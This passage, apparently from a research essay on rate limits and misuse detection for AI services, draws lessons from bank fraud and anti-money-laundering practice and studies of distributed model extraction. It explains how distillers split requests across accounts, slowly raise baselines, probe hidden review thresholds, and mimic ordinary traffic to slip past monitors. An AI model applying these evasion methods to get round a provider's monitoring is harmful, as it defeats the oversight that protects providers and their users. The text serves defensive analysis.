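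Speed checks usually count over several windows at once. The system in *GPT-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Symbolic Regression in Financial Fraud Detection* (2024) uses eleven, from 15 minutes to 90 days. For each window, it calculates how often something such as a card number or shipping email has appeared and how much money was involved. It also records the device and internet address. If a thief uses one device to make a single payment with each of fifty stolen cards, the count is one for each card but fifty for the device.

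*Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs* (2019) adds up payments over 24 hours for each payment terminal as well as each cardholder. Many cards each used only a few times at one terminal therefore still produce a high count there.

*Feature engineering strategies for credit card fraud detection* (Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and colleagues, 2016) tested how much such counts help. From a large European card processor's records for January 2012 to June 2013, the researchers selected a group of 236,735 payments in which fraud was unusually common, at 1.5%. They trained several kinds of model on part of the data and tested them on another part. Some models used only the payment's own details, such as its amount and country. Others also used the number and total value of the customer's payments over periods ranging from the previous hour to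 the previous week.

To calculate each model's savings, the researchers subtracted the cost of investigating its alerts from the value of the fraud it caught, then divided the result by the total value of the fraud. Every kind of model did better with the counts. The paper reports in one place that savings doubled on average, and in another that they rose by 201%, which would mean they tripled. The increase reached 287% when the researchers added finer counts, such as payments of the same type in the same country, and a check on whether the customer usually pays at that time of day.

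These are large gains, but the researchers could not discuss the effect of individual counts in detail because the data was confidential. The study therefore supports counting over several periods without showing which periods matter most. Its models also weigh the counts alongside everything else about the payment, whereas a limit of 100 requests blocks the 101st regardless of what else the provider knows. Checking the time of day could be useful against paced misuse of an AI service, since few people send 99 requests an hour at four in the morning, although many legitimate programs do.

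Current systems still use short windows. *SR-Fraud* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reviews payments using counts for the last 10 and 30 minutes and the gaps between payments. According to its instructions, card testing, in which criminals try stolen cards to see which ones work, can produce a "deceptively consistent history", so the model must not treat an account as legitimate merely because its latest payment looks like earlier ones.

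### Limits that each shop applied alone

A strict velocity check can still fail if nobody adds up the attempts made in different places. Ali, Arief and colleagues at Newcastle University (2017) studied this in *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?*. They examined 389 of the world's most popular shopping and service websites and, using only their own cards, tested whether someone could work out missing card details by spreading guesses over many of them.

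Most of the sites limited guesses. Of the 389, 276 allowed six to ten guesses, 27 allowed five or fewer, 33 allowed 11 to 50 and six had no limit. The other 47 used 3D Secure, an extra check by the bank that issued the card, and were not vulnerable. But each site counted only its own guesses, so the 276 sites with limits of six to ten would together have allowed at least 1,656.

The researchers recovered the missing details of every Visa card they tested. Visa's network did not stop them, but Mastercard's detected the attempts after fewer than ten, even when they came through different sites. Mastercard was already counting attempts across its network, which receives them from all the shops, so this kind of counting was practical. The experiment did not measure how often criminals used this method.

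The team told Visa and 36 of the sites. Four weeks later, eight sites had changed something:

- Two made customers wait longer after each run of failed attempts.
- One, which had allowed unlimited attempts, set a limit of 100 per card in 24 hours.
- Three settled on limits per internet address, of five or ten attempts in 24 hours. Two of these had first tried a puzzle to block automated programs.
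- Two asked for the customer's address as well, which the researchers thought might even help an attacker, since it gave them another detail to guess.

The other 28 sites had changed nothing. A stricter limit at one site could not have stopped the guessing while hundreds of others still allowed it, so a site that paid for one was mostly protecting other people.

Visa has since given merchants and their banks a reason to act. Its monitoring programme, updated in June 2025, covers enumeration, the automated guessing or testing of card details. A merchant exceeds the threshold if enumeration accounts for at least 300,000 of its payment attempts in a month and at least 20% of the total (Visa, 2025). Solidgate, a payments company, says Visa identifies enumeration attempts with its own scoring system. A merchant that exceeds the threshold may have to pay $8 for each payment that is disputed or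 reported as fraud, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program VAMP*, a notice from the payments company Checkout.com.

The threshold is so high that a shop with five million payment attempts a month could receive 999,999 fraudulent ones and remain just below 20%. An attacker who spread a million attempts evenly over ten shops would keep each shop below 300,000. But the threshold determines when Visa penalises a merchant, not when it stops a guess, and Visa does not state in its rules how many guesses its network now allows on a single card.

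An AI company can see all the requests its own accounts make, much as Mastercard can see a card's purchases across different shops. But when a misuser also uses other companies' models, each company sees only part of the activity, as a single shop does. This is an argument for sharing data among providers.

### When delay helps the defender

Slowing a misuser down is useful if something could stop the misuse in the meantime. The owner of a stolen card may cancel it, for example. Because fraud investigations take time, the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation* assumes that a fraudulent payment comes to light about a week later. A check that allows five payments a day limits the thief to 35 in that week. Similarly, if an AI provider takes seven days to recognise a misuser's account, the account makes 3,500 requests under the daily limit of 500 but 16,632 under the hourly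 limit alone.

The provider's gain from a daily limit depends on how detection works. Suppose a misuser needs 2,000 requests from one account. The job takes less than a day under the hourly limit and four days under a daily limit of 500. If the provider has a 10% chance of finding the account on each day of use, the misuser finishes undetected 90% of the time under the hourly limit and 66% under the daily one. With a limit of 100 a day, the job takes 20 days and succeeds only 12% of the time. But slower use may be harder to notice. If the chance of detection falls in proportion to daily use, to 2.5% at 500 requests a day, the misuser again finishes undetected about 90% of the time, and the provider gains only the delay.

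Sometimes delaying misusers is enough to stop them. An influence campaign has to reach voters before polling day, and distillers want the newest model, as MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model showed. By the earlier estimate, collecting DeepSeek's training data for R1 would take at least 260,000 exchanges. One account would need 109 days under the hourly limit and 520 days with the daily limit, by which time the provider would probably have released a better model. But a distiller with 100 accounts would need about one day under the hourly limit and five with the daily limit, and few would mind waiting four more days.

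A misuser with no deadline loses little by waiting, as the Australian retailer's five years show. To catch one, a provider needs records that go back further than the misuse. If it deletes everything after 30 days, it will never see all of a 90-day job. It could keep each account's daily totals for a year or more and delete the requests themselves much sooner, since the totals take almost no space and reveal very little about what anyone asked.

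## Deciding whether a limit should be fixed, hidden, random or adaptive

Anyone who knows a limit can plan around it. A provider can make planning harder by hiding the limit, drawing it at random, or changing it in response to a customer's history or a new threat. All of these also burden honest customers, so whether they are worthwhile depends partly on how strongly people respond to a threshold they can see.

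### Bunching below a known threshold

Bunching is economists' term for a pile-up of transactions or incomes just on the favourable side of a threshold. To measure it, a researcher sorts transactions by size into narrow bins and fits a smooth curve to the bins away from the threshold. The curve estimates how many transactions each bin would hold if nobody cared about the threshold. Any excess over the curve just below the threshold is bunching.

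Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice?*, studied cryptocurrency trades just below a fixed threshold for identity checks. Under international standards from 2019, exchanges should check the identity of customers who make trades of 1,000 dollars or euros or more. Some countries adopted that threshold, others required exchanges to check every customer, and some had no rule yet. Nershi collected Bitcoin and Ethereum trades from 22 exchanges over two months in 2020, sorted them into bins 10 dollars or euros wide, and examined the ten bins just below 1,000.

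Suppose the curve predicts 200 trades in each of those ten bins, or 2,000 in all, and the exchange records 2,500. The excess is 500 trades, which Nershi would express as 2.5 average bins. On exchanges with the threshold, most estimates were between 2 and 3, though Bitcoin trades in yen reached 8 and Ethereum trades in yen showed no bunching. By the paper's own formula, an estimate of 2 to 3 means 20% to 30% more trades than expected across the ten bins, and an estimate of 8 means 80% more, although the paper describes these figures as two to eight times as many trades as expected.

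Trades did not bunch below 1,000 on exchanges that checked everyone or on exchanges that checked nobody. When the British Virgin Islands introduced the threshold in July 2020, the share of Bitcoin trades in the last $10 below it rose by 7.6 percentage points relative to unregulated exchanges. That comparison is weaker, because Nershi had only a few days of data from before the change and Bitcoin trades there were already bunching. Together, the results make it unlikely that a preference for round numbers explains the bunching. The identity check was free and customers had to pass it only once, so people who stayed below 1,000 were presumably avoiding identification. The data cannot show how many were criminals and how many just wanted privacy.

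The evidence on cash is less direct. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) reports a statistically significant rise in structuring at American banks and money service businesses in spring 2020, when many cash-heavy businesses had to close. Criminals had probably been mixing their money with those businesses' takings and switched to deposits below $10,000 when they no longer could.

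An AI provider cannot look for bunching at a usage limit in quite the same way. A limit of 100 requests a day stops everyone at 100, so honest heavy users pile up there too. The test works better at a threshold that only triggers an account review the user doesn't notice. Honest users' request counts should be spread smoothly around that threshold, so a pile-up just below it would suggest that somebody knows where it is.

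### Stale rules and missing coverage at TD Bank

A fixed threshold can also go out of date. The number of cash reports has risen by about 62% since the 2002 fiscal year, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), perhaps partly because inflation pushes more transactions over the threshold. A fixed limit on AI requests tends to become looser instead, because a request that once produced a paragraph may now start an hour of programming.

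TD Bank's automated monitoring used outdated rules and did not check most transactions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, from 2014 to late 2022 the bank added no new rules and made no substantive changes to the existing ones, although it removed at least nine. It applied the same dollar thresholds to a one-person business and a Fortune 500 company. In about 2011 it had switched off several rules on large cash transactions by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, and they stayed off until late 2022. When a colleague asked in 2021 what "the bad guys" thought of the bank, a manager in its anti-money-laundering department replied "Easy target" and mentioned the old rules.

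TD's monitoring system also had a separate problem with coverage. From about 2011, it left out domestic electronic payments between banks, most cheques, and transfers between TD's own accounts. Between January 2018 and April 2024 it missed 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or about $18.3 trillion. Most of that money was not necessarily suspicious, but no rule could have flagged any of it, even if every threshold had been halved. Adding the missing transactions to the system would have fixed the coverage but left the old rules no better.

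Zelle, a service for sending money from a phone, suffered from both. TD offered it from April 2017 but did not monitor it until March 2020. In August 2020, the bank added Zelle to two existing rules, which flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 in five days. Zelle's cap was $10,000 in 30 days, so a customer could hardly ever trigger either rule. In 2021, executives nevertheless told a regulator that the bank was monitoring Zelle.

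Checking whether limits cover all use is easier than checking whether a threshold is in the right place. An AI provider can compare the total number of tokens its models produced in a day with the total its limits counted, and any gap means that some use is escaping the limits.

### Testing a threshold from both sides

Banks test an alert level by reviewing cases just above and just below it. *Tuning Suspicious Transaction Monitoring Scenarios*, a guide by the consultancy Protiviti, describes how a bank changes the level in a test copy of its system and has staff review the alerts the new level would have produced. The level is too high if many cases just below it turn out to be suspicious, and too low if almost none just above it do, which wastes reviewers' time.

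Suppose an AI provider reviews every account that makes more than 1,000 requests in a day, and finds misuse in 90 of the 300 such accounts. Another 2,000 accounts make between 800 and 1,000 requests. The provider reviews 100 of these, chosen at random, and finds misuse in 12. That suggests about 240 of the 2,000 are bad accounts, although the sample is small and the true number could easily be anywhere from 140 to 400. Lowering the threshold to 800 would mean about eight reviews for each additional bad account found, compared with about three at the old threshold. The provider can then decide whether finding those accounts justifies the extra staff.

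The test is only useful if the provider acts on it. According to the US Department of Justice's *Manhattan US Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against US Bancorp*, the bank set its alert levels according to how many staff it had, and its tests regularly found that it should have filed suspicious activity reports on more than 25% of the cases it sampled below those levels. U.S. Bancorp stopped testing instead of lowering the levels, because it lacked the resources to investigate more alerts, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2018). For most of the period, it had only 25 to 30 people investigating alerts.

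A senior TD executive knew of a case like this and contrasted the other bank's conduct with TD's careful testing, but by then TD had effectively stopped testing too. From 2018 to 2022 it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 American rules. White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ's First Money Laundering Plea by a Major Financial Institution* reports that TD's plea agreement now requires periodic threshold testing.

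*Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), from Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, found that banks there reviewed their systems every 12 to 24 months, and that some also did so after a surge in alerts or the launch of a new product. Two years would be a long time for an AI provider, whose products can change several times in that period. Reviewers who look at one account at a time may also miss an operation split across thirty accounts, because each account may look normal on its own.

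### Hidden alert levels

American banks usually combine the public $10,000 threshold with secret alert levels below it. A customer who passes an alert level sees nothing happen, but an employee may review the transaction.

*Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023) tested whether criminals had discovered the secret levels at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. A launderer who splits a large payment removes one transaction from above the level and adds several below it, so the researchers added the excess of transactions just below each level to the shortfall above it. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data and would have taken the result as a sign of a leak if the sum was above zero in at least 95% of them.

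The test found no sign of splitting in about 50,000 transactions of one kind and 250,000 of another, all from 2019. When the bank later abolished one of the levels, the sizes of the transactions it had covered did not detectably change. This is encouraging, but the test can miss a small leak. In simulations, it detected splitting when criminals split 0.5% of transactions. When they split 0.1%, it failed on the set of 50,000, so about 50 split transactions in a year could have gone unnoticed. It would also miss a launderer who knew the level and stayed far below it.

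Staff can leak secrets of this kind. Jensen and colleagues point out that bank employees have repeatedly helped launderers. An employee who takes bribes to open accounts could presumably sell an alert level as well. Criminals may not even need to know the alert level. Sze, who laundered money through other people's accounts at TD, tried many banks and chose the one he found most permissive.

A user can find an AI service's hidden usage limit within a day by sending requests until the service refuses one. A hidden threshold for review is harder to find. An evader with cheap accounts can still learn roughly where it is by seeing which accounts survive, so hiding it deters evaders only about as much as the cost of the accounts needed to find it. The provider can slow this process by closing accounts after varying delays and by relying on several signals at once.

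Secrecy can also hurt the provider. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) showed in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* that hiding a rule can make decisions based on it less accurate, because people respond to their guesses about the rule and some guess wrong. An honest developer who hears a rumour that the provider closes accounts above 80 requests may open a second account to be safe, and so look like an evader. It therefore seems best to publish the limit at which the service refuses requests, because developers need it to plan, and to hide only the usage levels that prompt someone to look more closely.

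### A random limit

Suppose a provider draws a new limit for each account every day, anywhere between 50 and 150 requests with equal probability, and refuses requests beyond it. The limit averages 100, so over time an evader gets as many requests as under a fixed limit of 100. With a hundred accounts, the evader's daily total would typically vary by only about 3%. Almost all the uncertainty would fall on honest customers with one account, who would typically get 29 requests more or fewer than the average and could not tell in the morning whether the day's work would fit.

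Randomness can deter somebody only if passing the limit costs more than a refusal. Suppose instead that every account may make up to 150 requests, but at the end of the day the provider closes any account that has passed its secret limit for that day. Let *B* be the value of each request to the evader, after paying for it, and let *a* be the cost of replacing the account. The evader keeps the answers received before the closure. The expected gain from making *x* requests, where *x* is between 50 and 150, is

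*Bx* − *a*(*x* − 50) / 100

Each request beyond the 50th gains the evader *B* and raises the chance of losing the account by one percentage point, which costs *a*/100 on average. The evader therefore stops at 50 if *a* is greater than 100*B*, and goes to 150 and accepts losing the account if *a* is less. If the account costs $5 to replace, the evader stops at 50 when each extra request is worth less than 5 cents. If it costs only the 26 cents of an average American phone verification, that threshold falls to about a quarter of a cent, and few evaders would stop at 50.

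The evader would behave the same way if the provider announced that it would close every account that passed 50 requests. The random limit differs only in being gentler on people who go slightly over. At 60 requests it closes one account in ten, whereas the fixed rule would close all of them.

Closing accounts immediately makes the random limit more effective. An account that is still open after 100 requests has a limit between 100 and 150, so the next request has about a 2% chance of exceeding it, compared with 1% at the start of the range. The evader should stop when the expected cost of losing the account exceeds the value of another request, which happens at 150 − *a*/*B* requests if *a* is less than 100*B*. With $2 accounts and requests worth 4 cents, the evader would aim for 100 requests. If accounts were closed only at the end of the day, the same evader would go to 150.

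A patient evader with many accounts has little reason to risk exceeding a random limit. If a $5 account would otherwise last 20 days, keeping it to 50 requests a day yields 1,000 requests for half a cent each. Pushing it to 150 a day yields only 150 requests, for 3.3 cents each, because the account lasts one day. The evader therefore treats the random limit as a fixed limit of 50 and buys twice as many accounts as under a fixed limit of 100.

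Honest customers also keep their usage low, but they can't buy more accounts. A firm whose software depends on its account might lose thousands of dollars if the provider closed it, so the firm would never go above 50. The threat of closure restrains people in proportion to what they have to lose, and a professional evader with throwaway accounts has very little to lose.

### Random reviews and the theory behind them

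A better use of randomness is to choose which accounts to review, since an honest customer who passes keeps the account. Nershi similarly proposes that cryptocurrency exchanges check customers at random, with a probability that depends on the size of the trade.

If the chance of a check is proportional to a transaction's size, splitting the transaction doesn't reduce the expected number of checks. Suppose an exchange checks 2% of $500 trades and 1% of $250 trades. A launderer with $100,000 needs 200 trades of $500 or 400 trades of $250, and can expect four checks either way. The chance of avoiding all of them is about 2%. A customer who makes two $500 trades has a 96% chance of not being checked. An AI provider could likewise make an account's chance of review proportional to its use. Thirty small accounts would then attract as many reviews, on average, as one large account with the same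 total use, although each review would show the provider a smaller part of the operation.

Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game, in which one side decides how often to inspect and the other decides whether to break the rules. Melvin Dresher studied such games at the RAND Corporation in 1962, in connection with arms control. If an evader gains 100*B* by making 150 requests instead of 50, and loses an account worth *a* whenever a review catches the misuse, then reviews deter the evader if their probability is greater than 100*B*/*a*. For requests worth one cent each, the provider would have to review 20% of accounts that cost $5, but only 3.3% of accounts that cost $30. Even reviewing every account would not deter an evader whose accounts cost 26 cents, because the extra requests are worth a dollar, so choosing accounts at random saves the provider work only when accounts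 are expensive.

Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can do better by announcing a plan of random inspections and keeping to it. A provider could therefore tell customers what share of heavily used accounts it reviews each month, as long as it does not say which ones. This would also let honest customers judge how likely a review is.

Newer research studies people who change how they appear to an automated rule. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) modelled a designer who publishes a rule and people who alter their behaviour to satisfy it whenever they gain more than they lose by doing so. The designer can allow for this by making the rule stricter, but a stricter rule also catches more honest people, as halving a usage limit does. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) showed that, in general, protecting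 a rule from gaming puts a greater burden on people who deserve to pass.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, found that a rule whose chance of accepting somebody rises gradually can remove the incentive to game it, because no small change brings a large benefit. They also found that once people stop gaming the rule, the designer can make more accurate decisions by returning to a sharp threshold, but people then start gaming again. A provider that adopts random reviews therefore has to keep them even when switching back to a fixed limit would at first be more accurate.

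### Limits based on a customer's history

TD Bank had no rule that looked for changes in a customer's behaviour, although the U.S. Department of Justice calls such changes a standard indicator of suspicious activity. Other banks set alert levels a certain number of standard deviations (a measure of how much a figure usually varies) above the average of past transactions. If one AI customer averages 40 requests a day with a standard deviation of 10, and another averages 400 with a standard deviation of 100, alert levels set at three standard deviations above average would be 70 and 700. A single level of 500 for both would miss a jump to 300 by the first customer and regularly flag the second on ordinary busy days.

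However, a patient evader can raise the baseline. Suppose the provider flags any account whose use on one day is more than twice its average for the previous 30 days. An evader who has been making 20 requests a day and increases that by 5% daily will never set off the alert, and after 60 days will be making more than 370 requests a day. The provider can also compare use with the account's first month or with similar customers, but honest firms that grow quickly will then set off the alert too.

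The rule still slows the evader. Over the first 20 days of that growth, the account makes about 690 requests, compared with 2,000 under a fixed limit of 100 a day. If the provider usually finds bad accounts within 20 days, and a $5 account can start growing at once, the added cost per request rises from a quarter of a cent to about 0.7 cents. The rule achieves much less if accounts survive for months, so adaptive limits depend on fairly quick detection.

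A new customer has no history, so a provider has to start from what similar customers do. HKMA found that all the banks it reviewed divided customers into groups, for example by occupation, type of business or size of transactions. It also found that poor grouping produced more false positives and could leave risky customers unmonitored. On an AI service, evaders could pose as members of the group with the highest limits, or change what counts as normal for a group. If the provider reviews the most active 1% of accounts in a group, and an evader adds thousands of busy accounts to it, the activity needed to trigger a review rises for everyone in the group, and most of the evader's accounts fall below it.

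### Limits that rise with trust

A limit that rises with trust, like Anthropic's usage tiers, makes established accounts more valuable, so an evader has more to lose from a review (a higher *a* in the inspection game). But a higher tier also increases what the evader can gain. If an account costs ten times as much to replace and allows ten times as many extra requests, the provider still has to review the same share of accounts.

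Trust also gives evaders a reason to look for accounts with a clean record. Sze's network used new bank accounts and some existing ones that had previously shown no suspicious activity. A stolen account on an AI service can have the same advantage. If a trusted customer's pattern of use suddenly changes, the provider could ask them to log in again before reducing their limit.

Developers need to know how much usage they can rely on, whatever formula the provider uses. Software can wait or slow down as it approaches a published limit of 100 requests, but a limit that changes from day to day can break a customer's product without warning. A reasonable compromise is for the provider to guarantee a published minimum and vary the limit only above it, based on the customer's history and how much the provider trusts them. The provider would reduce a customer's limit below the minimum only if it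 had evidence of misuse, and would tell the customer.

### Temporary local changes

Regulators sometimes lower a threshold for a limited time in one area. Congress gave the Treasury this power in 1988 because launderers were keeping their transactions below $10,000. The orders last up to 180 days, and the Treasury can renew them. They are normally secret because, as the Treasury explained in 1989, criminals who learned of one would move to a branch it did not cover. In 1991, the Treasury sent an order to a single money-transfer business after an informant uncovered wrongdoing there.

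In March 2025, FinCEN publicly ordered all money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money-transfer shops, in 30 ZIP codes near the southwest border to report cash transactions between $200 and $10,000. More than a million people lived in the area, and some of the ZIP codes did not border any of the others.

*Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, describes how the order affected one small shop in San Diego. The order covered at least 99% of the shop's transactions, although the shop had never handled one above $10,000. The owner estimated that the reports would take 14 to 17 hours a day. During the week the order was in force, she lost 50% to 60% of the customers to whom she explained it. Some said they would go to shops in other ZIP codes, and one such shop was a five-minute drive away.

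These customers were mostly people on low incomes who feared being put on a list of criminals. A launderer could make the same short drive, although these customers' departure doesn't show whether any did. Secrecy was supposed to prevent such evasion, but FinCEN gave it up by publishing the order.

In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to keep the order blocked in Southern California. The majority found that the order was probably a general rule, so FinCEN should have opened it to public comment first, and that FinCEN had failed to consider the cost to businesses. A separate appeal over the order in Texas was still pending in September, according to The Identity Project's *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026).

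FinCEN had meanwhile raised the lower figure to $1,000 to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses, according to *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*. The current version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), is also public and runs until 1 March 2027. It encourages businesses to file suspicious activity reports on customers who try to evade the $1,000 threshold, so FinCEN evidently expects some people to structure around that one too.

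An AI provider can make temporary changes more easily. It could lower the limit for new accounts in the first weeks after releasing a model, when distillers are most eager to use it. The change would apply across its whole service, though evaders could switch to older accounts or other companies' models.

That switching also makes the results easy to misread unless the provider measures the evader's total requests. Suppose an evader has 2,000 accounts that each make 100 requests a day, and the provider temporarily limits half of them to 50. The evader raises the other half to 140. The two groups then differ by 90 requests per account, which makes the limit look very effective, but the evader's total has fallen only from 200,000 requests a day to 190,000.

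## Detecting use that is divided among accounts

A provider can add up the use of several accounts only if it knows that they belong to one party. It rarely has proof, so it has to infer common ownership from what the accounts share and how people use them.

### Signals that link accounts

Anthropic connected DeepSeek's accounts partly through shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In their September advisory, the American agencies also mention similar registration details and frequent switching between models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

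Similar prompts can also link accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. One such prompt is ordinary, but Anthropic treats tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, as a sign of distillation.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum, use that is high for the subscription, and throughput on the scale of a business. These signals suggest that an individual account may not be what it seems, but they don't reveal which other accounts belong with it. According to the summary of the agencies' advisory in Pogorelec (2026), *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, misusers farm accounts because pools of premium accounts let them spread requests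 and avoid usage limits.

Honest customers can show every one of these signs:

| Signal | Honest users who may show it |
| --- | --- |
| Shared payment or registration details | A family, or a firm that pays for its employees' accounts |
| Synchronised timing | A company that spreads one queue of work over several API keys |
| Repeated prompt structure | Students with the same assignment, or a company's scripts |
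| Heavy use for the price of the subscription | A programmer who leaves a coding assistant running |
| Maximum use from the first day | A firm that has just moved from another provider |
| Business-scale throughput | A large customer, or a researcher testing the model |

Combining signals helps less than one might expect, because honest accounts that show one signal may also show the others. Suppose 1% of honest accounts share a card with another account, 2% are active at the same hours as another account and 5% send nearly the same prompts as another account. If these signals were independent, only one honest account in 100,000 would show all three. But if a firm pays for ten accounts with one card and runs the same script on each every morning, all ten accounts will show all three signals.

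The amount of use may reveal very little about whether an account is being misused. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) describes how a distillation account might differ from an honest heavy user's, based on simulation settings rather than measurements of real accounts. The distiller has about 4 sessions a day with 33 requests each, and the honest user about 5 sessions with 25. These totals, 132 and 125 requests a day, are too close for a daily limit to separate the two. The distiller's requests come about 3 seconds apart at fairly regular intervals, while the honest user's come about 12 seconds apart and much less regularly. The distiller's prompts also vary less. These differences appear only after a period in which the distiller sends harmless requests and looks like a casual user.

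### Following divided money through a graph

Banks have worked on a similar problem for longer. Researchers draw a transaction graph, with accounts as points and payments as arrows between them. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) lists patterns that exist only across several accounts, such as money that fans out from one account to many or moves in a circle. Each payment in the pattern may look ordinary.

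Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *GARG-AML against Smurfing*, score each account's risk of smurfing from its second-order network, which consists of the accounts it deals with and the accounts those deal with in turn. In a simplified example, account A sends $9,000 to each of ten accounts, and each of them sends $8,800 to account B. A bank that looked only at A's own payments might take A for an employer paying ten people, but A's second-order network would also show that all ten accounts send most of the money on to B.

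A simple score is the share of possible links between the two layers that exist. For A, the first layer has ten accounts and the second has one, and all ten possible links exist, so the score is 100%. If a real employer's ten staff pay 40 shops and landlords between them, with 60 of the 400 possible links, the employer scores 15%.

The score falls quickly if the ten intermediaries also make ordinary purchases. If each pays six shops as well as B, and there are 55 shops in all, only 70 of the 560 possible links exist, and A's score drops to 12.5%, below the employer's. The bank can correct for this by counting only accounts that quickly pass on most of what they receive. The intermediaries pass on 98% of A's money to B, while an employee's wages go to many places over a month. *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (2026) describes a system that uses such a pass-through ratio, along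 with running counts of how many accounts pay in and out, because it must decide too quickly to use a more elaborate method.

Ordinary payments also interfere with more elaborate detection methods. *SALT-GNN* (2026) notes that a suspicious transfer is easier to isolate at an account that receives few payments than at one that receives many normal ones. This helps a launderer who uses a busy shop's account, and a distiller whose reseller mixes the distiller's requests with those of other customers.

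Launderers also vary their patterns. One may use eight intermediaries this week and thirteen the next, or leave the money in place for an extra day. *BlazingAML* (2026) therefore breaks each known pattern into stages and allows some variation in the structure and timing of each. In the example, the first stage would look for an account that pays several others within a few days, and the next for a common recipient. A looser description catches more launderers, but it also flags more families whose members send money to the same relative.

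### Few confirmed examples

To train or test these methods, researchers need transactions that they know to be laundering, and few are available. Banks can't freely publish their customers' payments, and a bank that files a suspicious activity report may never learn whether it was right. Deprez and colleagues tested their score on two public laundering datasets, and on large random networks to check that it could handle networks of that size. Many other researchers use IBM's AMLworld, a set of synthetic transactions. The makers of synthetic data know which payments are criminal because they planted them, but a method that does well on the data may have learned patterns specific to the simulation, which real criminals may not follow.

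Real bank records can make a detection method look less accurate than it is, because a method that finds laundering the bank never noticed will seem to have raised a false alarm. Still, *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* cites earlier research that got strong results with a graph method on real data from the Norwegian bank DNB.

The labels may also be too coarse. Investigators may know that an account took part in laundering without knowing which of its 400 payments were involved, and many methods need a label for every payment. *TRACK* (2026) treats each account as a bag of payments and learns only from labels on the bags. An AI provider that bans a reseller's account has much the same problem, since it knows the account was fraudulent but not which requests came from a distiller and which from ordinary customers.

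A provider can draw a graph of its accounts by linking any two that share a card, a phone number or a device. If account 1 shares a card with account 2, and account 2 shares a phone number with account 3, all three fall into one group. But a university's internet address could link thousands of unrelated users, so the provider has to ignore details that many accounts share, or require two separate links before grouping accounts.

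An AI provider's graph of accounts lacks the most useful feature of a bank's, which is a point where the divided pieces are recombined. A launderer has to recombine divided money before spending it as one sum, often in an account that some bank can examine, whereas a misuser recombines divided answers on their own computer, where no AI provider can see them.

### Comparing what accounts ask for

When payment and network details fail to link the accounts, the provider can still examine their requests. Older detectors are designed for a distiller who runs a whole campaign through one account. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes one that instead evaluates a stretch of incoming traffic that may mix several users' requests.

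Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested how far a provider can get with requests alone. The method works in weekly steps:

1. It turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its topic, and summarises each account's requests for the week.
2. It compares each account with ordinary traffic from the previous four weeks, so that a topic popular with everybody doesn't look suspicious.
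3. It looks for a group of accounts that depart from ordinary traffic in the same direction, even if each departs only slightly.
4. It raises an alarm if that group stands out more than the most distinctive groups of past weeks did.

Khilar planted 50 colluding accounts in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In the development tests, the accounts sent a total of about 1,640 requests a week, fewer than five a day each, so no ordinary usage limit would have affected them. On 17 weeks of data not used in the design, the monitors detected campaigns based on standard training datasets in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When the distiller mixed in natural-looking requests, the best version still detected 50% to 96%. Monitors that examined one account at a time detected almost nothing.

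The distiller can evade detection better by choosing requests that resemble real users' requests, but these are less useful for training a model. Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each kind of campaign. Campaigns that escaped every detector improved the model's mathematics at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did.

Honest groups limit what this kind of monitor can detect. Hundreds of students may send the same problems before a deadline, and a campaign has to stand out more than they do to be caught. Researchers who ran a standard mathematics test through three or ten accounts would have set off one version of the monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillers did. If honest customers behave exactly like a given campaign in one week out of ten, and the provider will accept a false alarm in only one week out of a hundred, it can catch that kind of campaign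 at most 10% of the time, however good its algorithm for reading requests is.

Detection was also easier in the test than it would be on a real service. The 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of those the monitor examined, and Khilar found no usable detector when colluders made up 2.5% or less. The nearly 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba would be about 2.5% of a service with a million active accounts, and many services are larger. Detection also fell sharply when a distiller increased traffic slowly while the monitor was still learning what was normal.

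### Working outwards from a few known accounts

A provider that has identified some of a campaign's accounts can use them to find others. When Khilar's monitor raised a correct alarm, nearly all the accounts it named were colluders, but they made up only 12% to 31% of the campaign. Given 30% of the colluders to start with, Khilar could find 96% to 100% of them by looking for accounts whose requests moved in the same direction. This result somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the method was given the campaign's size and used an ideal threshold.

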